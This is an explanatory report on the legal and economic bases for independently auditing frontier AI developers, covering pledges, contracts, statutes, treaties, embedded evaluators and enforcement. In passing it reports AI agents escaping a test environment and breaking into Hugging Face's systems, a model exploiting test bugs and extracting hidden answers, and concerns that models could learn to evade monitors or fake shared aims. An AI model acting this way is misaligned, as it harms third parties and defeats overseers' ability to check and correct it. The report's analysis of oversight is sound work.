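# Can an AI developer refuse an independent audit? Pledges, statutes, treaties and their enforcement

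## What an audit right is, and what it means for a developer to object

An audit right is an entitlement to examine a company, including things it does not publish, to check its claims, controls or conduct. Listed companies have to show their accounts to financial auditors, and drug makers have to admit government inspectors. Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, and several laws set the threshold at models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Outsiders do examine Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, but mostly because those companies allow it, and the companies can usually withdraw their permission.

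This arrangement drew criticism after an incident in July 2026, when autonomous agents running on OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argued that the public knew of such failures only because the developers had chosen to report them, and that no independent institution would have discovered them otherwise. That slightly overstates the case for this incident, since Hugging Face's own security team had noticed suspicious activity. But a victim's security team has no access to the records of the company the agents came from.

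An evaluation tests what a model can or will do, such as how long a programming task it can complete. In an audit, an outside party uses non-public information to check whether a developer's claims, controls or conduct meet a stated standard. An audit may include evaluations, or it may consist of reading incident records and asking engineers how they responded. An inspection is an examination of premises, records or systems under national or international public authority. Usage varies, and Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, apply "evaluation" to organisations as well as models. They also define a frontier AI audit so strictly that, in their judgement, the practice did not yet exist in full at the end of 2025.

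### Who examines frontier developers, and what they ask for

The best-known examiner is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that measures what models can do and reviews developers' own risk reports. METR accepts no payment for this work, though Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and free use of their models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in early 2026 in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models. Apollo Research, another evaluator, looks for models that work covertly against their developers. Commercial firms have begun to enter the field. Anthropic has named Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator, meaning an outsider who works inside the developer with continuing access.

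Government testers, chiefly the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute, also need developers' agreement to get access. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) calls the arrangements "voluntary agreements" and reports that CAISI found two previously unknown vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, and used them to build an attack that succeeded about half the time. In August 2026 the White House briefed selected companies on a new voluntary framework for government reviews of advanced models. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* reported that officials would not publish the framework, and that people in the industry expected some companies to stay out because they knew too little about it.

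The access an auditor needs depends on the claim it has to check. Brundage and colleagues list model internals, training processes, the allocation of computing power, governance records and interviews with staff. As of December 2025, most evaluators had only the access of an ordinary customer, who sends a model a question and reads the answer.

METR (2026) ran into the limits of outside testing when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. The model exploited bugs in the tests and extracted hidden answers more often than any public model METR had run on the same set-up. METR tried to estimate the length of task, in human working time, that the model could complete half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR was somewhat reassured that the model misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI's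 monitoring would catch worse behaviour. It also warned that a later model with a cleaner record might only have learned to evade the monitors, and that a conventional test before release cannot establish whether such a model behaves better or hides its misbehaviour. To establish that, an examiner needs deep access to the developer's internal systems.

Staff matter for a different reason. They can tell an auditor about documents it would not know to request. "They tell you what you're missing," Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said of employees in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

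Developers have reasons to resist an audit other than hiding danger. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) points to trade secrets and to personal information in company data. Even a customer's access can help someone extract training data or copy a model's abilities into a cheaper one. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, developers also worry that evaluators will take what they learn to a rival. These concerns are hard to resolve because the same document often contains both trade secrets and evidence of a risk. A training log, for example, records how the company makes its product and what behaviour the company rewarded.

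### Four bases of an audit right

An audit right can be based on consent, a contract, a statute or a treaty. That basis determines who must provide access, who is entitled to it, and who can go to court if it is not provided.

| Basis | Who owes access | To whom | Who can sue over a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody, for the access itself |
| Contract | The developer, as far as it has promised access | The auditor, or whoever else signed | The other party to the contract |
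| Statute | The developer | The state, and sometimes the auditor | Usually a regulator or attorney general; the auditor only if the statute lets it |
| Treaty | The state that has jurisdiction over the developer | The other member states | Another member state, where the treaty provides a forum |

METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much control a developer keeps when an audit depends on its consent. OpenAI supplied the model, METR worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published text. By an informal understanding, the staff checked only for confidential material, and METR says it changed no conclusions at their request. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR told readers not to treat the work as "robust formal oversight". A developer that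 withdraws its consent breaks no duty to the auditor. If it had publicly promised access, customers or investors might accuse it of misleading them, but a lawsuit over the promise is not a way to get the developer's logs to the auditor before a release.

METR's non-disclosure agreement is a contract that obliges METR to keep information secret. A contract creates an audit right only if the developer promises in it to show something. Outsiders can seldom tell how many contracts do this because, as Brundage and colleagues report, developers grant access under bespoke contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. One that Reuters saw could bar the evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. If a developer breaks a promise of access, the auditor can sue, but American and English courts ordinarily award money and order a party to perform the contract only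 when money would be inadequate. A nonprofit that charges nothing will have trouble showing a financial loss, so it would have to persuade a judge that money cannot substitute for the promised material.

An auditor has statutory standing when a legislature has made its access a legal duty of the audited company. Not every audit law does this. A legislature can require developers to hire an auditor but leave the two to agree on the terms of access. The auditor's rights then come only from its contract, though the developer must answer to a regulator if the audit fails. Illinois has passed an AI audit law, and Goyal and colleagues cite recent laws in New York City, California and the European Union that require audits or related assessments. What such laws cover depends on their wording. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents", but its definition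 centres on death, bodily injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. The Hugging Face breach began inside an evaluation, and Goyal and colleagues note that it triggered no mandatory report.

An inspector has a right of entry under a treaty when one state has promised other states that it will let inspectors in. Treaties bind states, not developers, so if a developer refuses entry, its government is in breach. That government needs a domestic statute that lets its officials compel access to the developer's servers and engineers. Other governments can protest, take the matter to the treaty's governing body or, if the treaty allows, go to an international court, but they cannot ordinarily sue the company for entry.

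### The forms an objection takes

Developers can refuse an audit outright, or they can limit it by restricting access, narrowing its scope or providing material late. The outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach had all three limits. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Goyal and colleagues report that the researchers could not query the main model involved in the breach, though the review was otherwise cooperative. OpenAI and the researchers had agreed on seven questions beforehand, and according to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had asked them to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July. OpenAI's own report covered the period from before the attack to the days after it. The researchers received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last of their three visits, after they had flagged gaps. Nothing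 in Reuters' account suggests that OpenAI held the transcripts back on purpose, but late material leaves an auditor less time to examine it whether or not the delay is deliberate.

Auditors call a restriction a scope limitation when it stops them from gathering the evidence that a conclusion needs, so a narrow assignment doesn't always qualify. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. It acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assignment was "less expansive" than METR had proposed, as Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) pointed out. METR had envisaged a broad survey of misaligned behaviour, but the agreement covers one large training run. METR can still reach sound conclusions about that run. The limitation would matter if METR or a reader drew a conclusion about OpenAI's models in general.

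OpenAI also restricts whom Apollo's assessors can talk to. They may talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance, and if anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI answers that assessors can ask to speak to more employees and that no standards for such arrangements exist yet. Both points are fair, but an employee with something awkward to report still cannot do so without OpenAI knowing.

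A developer may only have to wait for an arrangement with assessors to end. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, reports that Apollo's team will work inside OpenAI for four months and Transluce, another assessor, for six weeks. A second METR assessment depends on METR and OpenAI agreeing on its scope, and OpenAI would not break any promise by never agreeing.

After the auditor has seen the evidence, the developer may still control what is published. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what embedded evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish, but that it reserves the right to approve the reports of new ones. OpenAI said that it redacts confidential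 information but does not seek approval over whole reports. Apollo's terms with OpenAI are among the better ones for an auditor. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the removal affects its conclusions. Apollo may publish what it learns from conversations with staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm, Apollo may say so.

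It makes sense for a developer to challenge an audit demand in court only if whoever made it can compel access. The developer asks a judge to set aside or narrow the demand, for example because it covers trade secrets that have no bearing on safety. Even a failed challenge can delay access for weeks, until the evidence no longer matters.

A developer's power to object can also affect an audit even if the developer never uses it. METR and Redwood stood by their report on the breach and said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed from it. They also said that they had been wary of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this risk had influenced their judgement in drafting, editing and redacting the report.

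### What enforcement obtains

Enforcement can mean obtaining access, punishing refusal or withholding a benefit. An authority obtains access through a court order backed by penalties for contempt, or by force, when officials enter under a warrant and copy the records. Punishment usually means a fine. The benefit withheld might be a licence, a place on the market, a government contract or an insurance policy.

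Fines and withheld benefits can leave the auditor without the evidence, because a developer can accept the penalty and still withhold its logs. A developer that forgoes a licence cannot sell the model, which may protect the public well enough from that product. But Brundage and colleagues observe that developers might use certain dangerous systems only inside their own companies, where a ban on sales has no effect. Penalties work by deterring developers that expect refusal to leave them worse off than disclosure. If a developer refuses anyway, the auditor has no evidence except the refusal itself.

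Material obtained through compelled access can be hard to use without the company's cooperation. The researchers at OpenAI had the company's help and still faced so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they rated as significantly worse than that of human researchers. Officials who seized the same files from a hostile company would have nobody to tell them which ones mattered.

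### A test case

Suppose a frontier developer plans to release a new model in three weeks. Its auditor asks for the training logs, for a version of the model without refusal training, and for interviews with the staff who trained and tested it. The developer refuses all three.

The logs would show what the developer rewarded in training and which warning signs its monitors raised. Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests, so a tester who has only the finished model may mistake unwillingness for inability. Developers have voluntarily shared comparable material. OpenAI gave METR what METR calls a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reproduces OpenAI's list of what the November assessors may receive, which includes training data, monitoring systems and discussions with researchers.

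This report evaluates any audit right by who can demand the material, what they can obtain over the developer's objection, how soon they can obtain it, and what happens to the developer if it refuses.

The answers can differ for each of the three items. Logs are existing files, and an official with a warrant can copy them. A version without refusal training may exist as an earlier saved copy of the model. If it doesn't, the company has to make one, and ordering a company to create something is a bigger step for a court than ordering it to hand something over. For interviews, a court can summon an engineer and require answers, subject to any right to stay silent, but it cannot make the engineer volunteer information that nobody thought to ask about.

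Three weeks is also short for an assessment. Transluce's first will take twice as long, even with OpenAI's agreement, and any dispute would add to that. An order that arrives in the fifth week still has some value because a developer can restrict or withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but customers will already have been using it for two weeks. If the developer has published the model's weights, the files that anyone can copy and run, it can no longer recall the model.

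## The view that agreement is enough: pledges, contracts and embedded evaluators

A developer that refuses all three requests in the test case breaches no duty if the audit depends on its consent. People who favour voluntary audits accept this, but they expect refusals to be rare because developers benefit from letting auditors in. They also argue that a company shows an auditor more when it cooperates willingly than when the law compels it.

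The Trump administration holds this view most firmly. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Developers take a more qualified position. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) argues that outside assessments validate safety claims and protect against blind spots, which supports inviting assessors without giving a reason to oppose a law. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants both outside assessment and legislation. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes principles for AI legislation. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by thezvi, reports that he offers them as a minimum and opposes a broad federal override of state laws.

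### The case for consent

Companies can act faster than legislatures. "Passing laws can take time, and AI is advancing very quickly," Amodei wrote in a September 2026 essay quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the *Lord of the Rings* character who takes a full day to say hello. Anthropic's own timetable supports his point. On 12 September Amodei promised to admit outside evaluators, and by 15 October six METR employees had desks at the company.

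Few people also have the expertise to evaluate AI models well. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic wants evaluators who understand how a test can go wrong, for instance when a model pretends to share its developer's aims. A developer can invite such people, whereas a government agency would first have to hire them.

Agreements are also easier to revise than statutes. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) says that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots. A law that had prescribed such tests would be poorly suited to today's agents. But a legislature can avoid this problem by writing only the duty to give access into the statute and letting a regulator set the methods.

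The argument from trust is harder to answer. According to Clubic, Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR's team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks, and nobody can order people to be that candid. The investigation of the Hugging Face breach also grew because OpenAI cooperated. Reuters reported that METR and Redwood had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, and that they praised the access OpenAI ultimately provided. A company forced to cooperate would have had little reason to go beyond the original request.

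Supporters also expect competitors, recruits and investors to punish a developer that withdraws. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match Anthropic's pledge on the day Amodei made it. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which Anthropic practices attracted them, and that those companies then take more interest in those practices. thezvi likes this approach but notes that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may exaggerate how much a practice mattered. Investors may care more, since Reuters reports that both companies are seeking trillion-dollar valuations in possible stock market listings.

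None of these people can react to a withdrawal they never hear about. In its pilot in early 2026, METR let any participating company leave silently, for any reason, until the company had approved the use of its non-public information. The companies had no right to approve METR's industry-wide report, and METR considered this an improvement on earlier arrangements. But a company could have left without harming its reputation. An agreement that relies on reputation has to let the auditor announce that access has ended.

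### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term Trump has told federal agencies to use instead of "artificial intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. A company should monitor its models during training and deployment, and keep them from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways. An internal team should check that these controls work, and an outside auditor should check them too. An independent board committee should receive everyone's reports and make sure the company fixes the problems.

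The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) gives the wording of the auditor clause. Each company is to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", who assesses whether its controls are "operating as intended". Because the company itself decides what the controls are intended to do, an auditor could find that weak controls work as intended, and the company would have satisfied the clause.

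Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the document establishes no common, government-appointed auditor and no single testing method, but the signatories promised to meet regularly and set standards. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's briefing, warns that such meetings may raise antitrust concerns, and reports that plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development. Amodei says that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging, and will require government support". The industry may therefore need the government's help even to negotiate common audit terms.

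The Accord has no penalty for a company that breaks it. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. The text allows for later legislation, since "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops. Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which Crowell & Moring says includes many of the same principles. Until such a law passes, a signatory that never hires an auditor breaks its promise to the president and five other companies, but no auditor has a legal claim against it.

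### From the pledges to signed agreements

Amodei's essay of 12 September went further than the Accord would. He asked every frontier developer to give a team of outsiders continuing access similar to an employee's. The team would check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as finished models. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, reported that the access would be permanent. Amodei also said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and days later OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence".

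The companies offered less generous terms in the negotiations that followed, if Reuters' two unnamed sources are right that both sought editorial control. One source also described measures against leaks: company staff might watch the evaluators at work, and an evaluator inside one developer might temporarily have to stay out of the others. A ban on simultaneous work would protect secrets without weakening the audit much. Observers would weaken it more, because employees may speak less freely in front of them and the company would learn what the evaluators suspect.

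Both companies dispute that account at least in part, though Anthropic keeps a right of approval over reports by evaluators new to it. OpenAI says that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions. The confidentiality clause in the contract Reuters saw is consistent with both the companies' account and the evaluators' worries. Technology companies routinely use such clauses, but the evidence for a safety audit's findings is often confidential, so a developer that cannot veto a finding may still be able to remove the evidence for it.

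More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, have signed an open letter in which evaluators set out their minimum conditions: independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. One of Reuters' sources said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October, and a week later the company announced its terms with METR.

Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can challenge these in public without revealing the redacted material. Clubic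 adds that METR's team accepted its own binding agreements, and that even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the team's work.

Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report and needs approval to publish. Faculty's independence is open to question. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, in Tom's Guide, reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly and already runs a joint business group with Faculty's owner, Accenture. The evaluators' letter opposes significant commercial ties of that kind, and Anthropic's own criteria, as Clubic reports them, exclude financial dependence on the company.

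OpenAI's agreements of 16 November give its four assessors less than Altman promised. thezvi points out that the assessors have no access to Slack, where much of a company's internal discussion happens, and that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The fourth assessor, Goodfire, studies the internal workings of models. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some of them. thezvi thinks the agreements plausibly satisfy the White House Accord, which OpenAI cited when it announced them, but not the pledge of employee-level access.

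There is a case for patience with these agreements, since METR will set its own priorities within the training run it examines, and OpenAI and Transluce plan a longer assessment with broader access in early 2027. ITPro reports that OpenAI calls the agreements a first phase, with more embedded work to follow.

It is also unclear how voluntary the agreements were. thezvi writes that no one was forcing OpenAI to do anything, while ITPro believes political pressure forced it to act. California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach and other incidents in the week of the announcement. The lawsuit cannot have started the negotiations, because OpenAI had already said on 9 October that it was finalising contracts with assessors. But by then federal and state investigations were under way, and several legislatures were writing audit laws. Two months of cooperation under those conditions are weak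 evidence of what developers would agree to without the threat of regulation.

### The OpenAI dismissals

An embedded evaluator needs employees who are willing to talk, but those employees depend on the company for their jobs. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal report in which people familiar with the matter said the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

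Two of the researchers link their dismissal to their contact with evaluators. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for the METR and Redwood investigation. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI had blamed his communication with METR but had put nothing in writing. He said that talking to METR was his job, and that he believed the real reason was his warnings about OpenAI's declining ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He denies sharing any of the company's intellectual property. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Wang wrote that OpenAI dismissed her for a different reason, opening an executive's email. She said she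 had once had access to it for work and could not get the IT staff to remove that access.

OpenAI denies that it punished anyone for raising concerns. In a statement of 9 October, printed in the Financial Express article *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described. It told NPR, whose report KJZZ carried, that each researcher had broken policy more than once and that the misconduct went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. METR declined to comment.

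Outsiders can't tell from these statements whether the dismissals were justified, but OpenAI's reply to NPR suggests that contact with the evaluator played a part in them. That alone may make other employees cautious, since Korbak says nobody told him which communication had been improper. Korbak and Balesni also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a reason to pull back from METR. OpenAI signed an agreement with METR six weeks later, though on a narrower subject than METR had proposed.

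### How the UK AI Security Institute lost access

A developer can also withhold consent because of its own government. In 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI signed memorandums with the US AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI. According to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*, the companies promised access to major new models before and after release. The British institute had tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release that June and passed the results to its American counterpart.

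In September 2026 the British institute missed at least one release, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic launched the model on 1 September without giving the institute access, although American testers had access. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, confirmed in a letter to a parliamentary committee chair that Anthropic had given no organisation outside the United States access to the model. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of testing before a release.

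On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Unnamed sources told Politico that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share the models with the institute until American authorities had tested them. A senior US official, also unnamed, told Politico that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model". Neither company answered ITPro's request for confirmation. De Zoete's letter shows that the institute tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release, so any such policy did not always prevent the institute from testing models early.

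If Politico's account is right, the companies may have been willing to share the models. The institute had what it calls "long-standing arrangements" with major developers, but these could not require Anthropic or OpenAI to put the institute's access ahead of a request from Washington, and better terms would not have removed that conflict.

### What contract law gives an auditor who is shut out

A signed agreement should protect an auditor better than a pledge does, for example if the developer closes the auditor's accounts in the third month of a six-month contract.

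Service contracts commonly include a termination clause that lets the client end the work on notice without giving a reason. A developer that gives the required notice under such a clause has not breached the contract, and the auditor can claim at most payment for work already done. American law implies a duty of good faith in performing a contract, but courts seldom let it override an express right to terminate. English law has no general duty of good faith.

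If the developer had no right to stop the audit early, the auditor can sue for breach. Courts try to put the auditor in the financial position it would have been in if the developer had kept to the contract, but the auditor has to prove its loss with reasonable certainty. A commercial firm can claim its lost profit, while an unpaid nonprofit might recover what it spent on preparation. The people an unexamined model might harm stand to lose more, but they are seldom parties to the contract.

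The parties can try to solve this by fixing a sum that the developer must pay if it withdraws access. American courts enforce such a clause if the sum is reasonable in light of the expected or actual loss, but not if it is a penalty. This standard is hard to meet when nobody can estimate the loss. English courts have been more flexible since a UK Supreme Court decision in 2015. They ask whether the sum is out of all proportion to a legitimate interest in having the contract performed, and an auditor's interest in seeing safety evidence could well count.

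An auditor whose loss has no market price has a better argument for specific performance, a court order to carry out the contract. But courts are reluctant to make orders they would have to keep supervising. In 1997 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, refused, partly for this reason, to make a supermarket chain keep a loss-making shop open as its lease required. American courts weigh the burden of supervision against the benefit of the order. An order to deliver a named set of files by Friday needs little supervision, but an order to host six evaluators for three months, answer their questions and keep their accounts working could bring the parties back to court every week. An auditor that wants an enforceable right should therefore list the material and the dates in its contract.

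A judge can issue a temporary order within days, while the case continues. In American courts the auditor has to show, among other things, that it will probably win and that waiting would do it irreparable harm. Judges are more willing to preserve an existing arrangement than to create a new one. This favours embedded evaluators, who can ask a court to let them keep the access they already have.

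Confidentiality duties usually survive the end of a contract. An auditor that loses access in the third month may be worried by what it saw and still be unable to publish it. If the contract makes the arrangement itself confidential, the auditor may not even be free to announce that it has left. American trade secrets law protects individuals who disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law, so it doesn't cover warnings about a model that is dangerous but legal.

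### When a broken pledge is deceptive

Some of the most important promises were public statements rather than contracts. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, can act against some broken public promises. Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. Under the agency's 1983 policy, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The agency presumes that express claims are material, and it does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone. Since the late 1990s, it has brought many cases against companies that broke their own privacy promises.

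Deception law applies most clearly to a developer that shuts out its auditor but continues to advertise independent audits, because that developer is making a false statement about the present. If it announces that the audits have ended, customers who sign up afterwards know the truth. Earlier customers might complain that they relied on the promise, but the developer will answer that the promise described a plan, which it later changed. Altman's pledge would be a difficult case. OpenAI can argue that the November agreements are a first step towards employee-level access, and the FTC would have to show that the promise mattered to people who buy its products. Deception law therefore gives a developer a reason to be open about withdrawing access, but does not oblige it to keep providing that access.

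The remedy is also slow. Most FTC deception cases end in a settlement and an order, often lasting 20 years, that forbids the company to repeat the conduct. The agency can generally seek civil penalties only if the company has violated an earlier order or a specific rule. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court also ended the agency's most common way of recovering money for consumers. An order can require outside audits, though. In 2011, more than a year after Google launched Buzz, a social network, the FTC settled charges that the launch had broken Google's privacy promises. The settlement required independent privacy assessments every two years for 20 years.

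Only the FTC can enforce Section 5, so an auditor or a customer has to persuade the agency to act or look for a claim under state law. Tom's Guide reports that the FTC has opened an industry-wide investigation of AI developers. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is also one of the officials Trump has chosen to lead the Super Intelligence Force, which coordinates federal AI policy for an administration that prefers self-policing. It is therefore unclear how readily the FTC would act, but a developer could not safely assume that it would ignore a false claim about audits.

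### The test case under consent

If the developer in the test case has only made a general pledge or signed the White House Accord, the auditor cannot demand the logs, the version without refusal training or the interviews. The developer could replace the auditor with one that asks for less and still say an independent auditor has assessed its controls.

Embedded evaluators with terms like METR's at Anthropic start from a stronger position. They have continuing access to internal systems and do not need to request each file, so they may already have read the logs. To block them, the developer would have to cut off their existing access, which they would notice at once. They would keep what they had learned, and on METR's terms they could publish their conclusions subject to narrow redactions. Staff interviews would be harder to protect, because a manager could discourage employees from talking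 without changing the evaluators' system access, and the evaluators might never find out.

If a contract promised all three items by a fixed date, a court might order the developer to hand over the logs before the release, provided the auditor filed within days and the judge saw no serious dispute about the wording. The court would be less likely to order the developer to build the version without refusal training, which does not exist yet, and no order would make the engineers speak openly. A developer that had kept the right to terminate could give notice and avoid the case. Any FTC action would come long after the release.

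The auditor's best remaining option is publicity. If its agreement allows, it can tell customers, investors and legislators before the release that the developer refused all three requests. That may persuade a company that is about to sell shares to cooperate. But a developer will still refuse if it expects disclosing its logs to hurt it more than a week of bad press.

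## The view that audits should be the price of market access

Some people think a developer's market access should depend on accepting audits. A developer could still refuse to open its files, but it would give up something it wants, such as a stock market listing, a government contract, insurance, protection from some lawsuits or the right to sell its model. Supporters want to use this kind of pressure because a developer can survive bad press more easily than the loss of its largest customers.

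Such a condition also changes who suffers from delay, because the developer can't make the sale until the auditor has finished.

### Assurance levels and what could depend on them

Brundage and colleagues set out a detailed version of this view for AI. They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade audits by how much outsiders can rely on the result. At AAL-1, an auditor spends a few weeks querying several versions of a model, reads a limited set of internal documents and trusts most of what the company says. An AAL-2 audit lasts months. The auditor samples the training logs, tests the model with its safeguards removed, repeats some of the company's own evaluations and interviews staff in several departments. At AAL-3, the auditor stays for years and may examine any system or decision. AAL-4 is meant to detect deliberate deception and includes unannounced inspections and tamper-evident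 records of how the company uses its computers.

In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues considered only AAL-1 achievable immediately. They recommended it as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Their very rough cost estimates were $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2 and several million dollars a year for the higher levels. Those sums are small for companies that hope for trillion-dollar valuations. The greater drawback for a developer is that an audit may expose its secrets and mistakes.

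A customer can write one of these levels into a contract. Brundage and colleagues want governments to require audits when they buy AI, with the strictest requirements for uses such as health care and defence. Insurers could apply similar pressure, but some have begun to exclude harm caused by AI from their policies. These exclusions often need government approval, and Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide quickly whether to grant it, so that businesses know which risks they carry themselves. A business that wants cover might then prefer an audited model because its insurer offers better terms. The researchers expect insurance to suit the risks of using AI better than the risks of developing frontier models, because those are much more uncertain.

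A legislature could also shield audited developers from some lawsuits. Brundage and colleagues are wary of this because a broad shield in exchange for a shallow audit would leave almost everyone worse off. They think the case for a shield is strongest when a user knowingly misuses a model in a way that even the best safeguards could not plausibly have prevented.

Brundage and colleagues don't expect markets to get every developer to accept audits, so they treat a direct legal mandate as a hedge in case commercial pressure proves too weak. Some developers may gain by cutting corners, which leaves careful ones with costs that their rivals avoid.

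### Why silence should count against a company

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed why sellers might reveal the quality of their goods even if no law required it. Suppose five developers sell equally capable models that differ in safety. A fully informed buyer would pay 100 for the safest model and 80, 60, 40 and 20 for the others. An auditor can prove each model's worth for free, but only if the developer agrees. If all five refuse, buyers can't tell the models apart and pay the average, 60.

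The developers worth 100 and 80 lose money at that price, so they let the auditor in. Buyers then realise that only the worse models remain unaudited, so they lower their offer, which gives the next developer a reason to disclose.

| Worth of the developers that still refuse | What buyers pay them | Who gains by disclosing |
|---|---|---|
| 100, 80, 60, 40, 20 | 60 | The developers worth 100 and 80 |
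| 60, 40, 20 | 40 | The developer worth 60 |
| 40, 20 | 30 | The developer worth 40 |
| 20 | 20 | Nobody |

Economists call this process unravelling. By the end, buyers correctly assume the worst of any developer that stays silent. Courts reason similarly when they draw an adverse inference, treating a party's failure to produce evidence as a sign that the evidence was unfavourable.

The result changes if disclosure is costly. Suppose an audit costs each developer 25 in fees, staff time and exposed secrets. The developers whose models are worth 100 and 80 still gain by disclosing. The developer whose model is worth 60 refuses, because it would keep only 35 after an audit, while buyers pay 40, the average value, for each of the three unaudited models. The developer whose model is worth 20 benefits from that refusal, because it also receives 40.

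A developer can also have an innocent reason to refuse. Suppose that audits are free again and that there are ten developers, two at each level. One of each pair can't admit an auditor for a reason unrelated to safety, such as a government's request. Of the five that can choose, those with models worth 100, 80 and 60 disclose, and those with models worth 40 and 20 refuse. That leaves seven unaudited models, worth about 51 on average, so buyers can infer little from a refusal, and the worst developers profit by refusing. If Washington asked Anthropic to launch Claude Mythos 5.1 without British testing, that was an innocent refusal.

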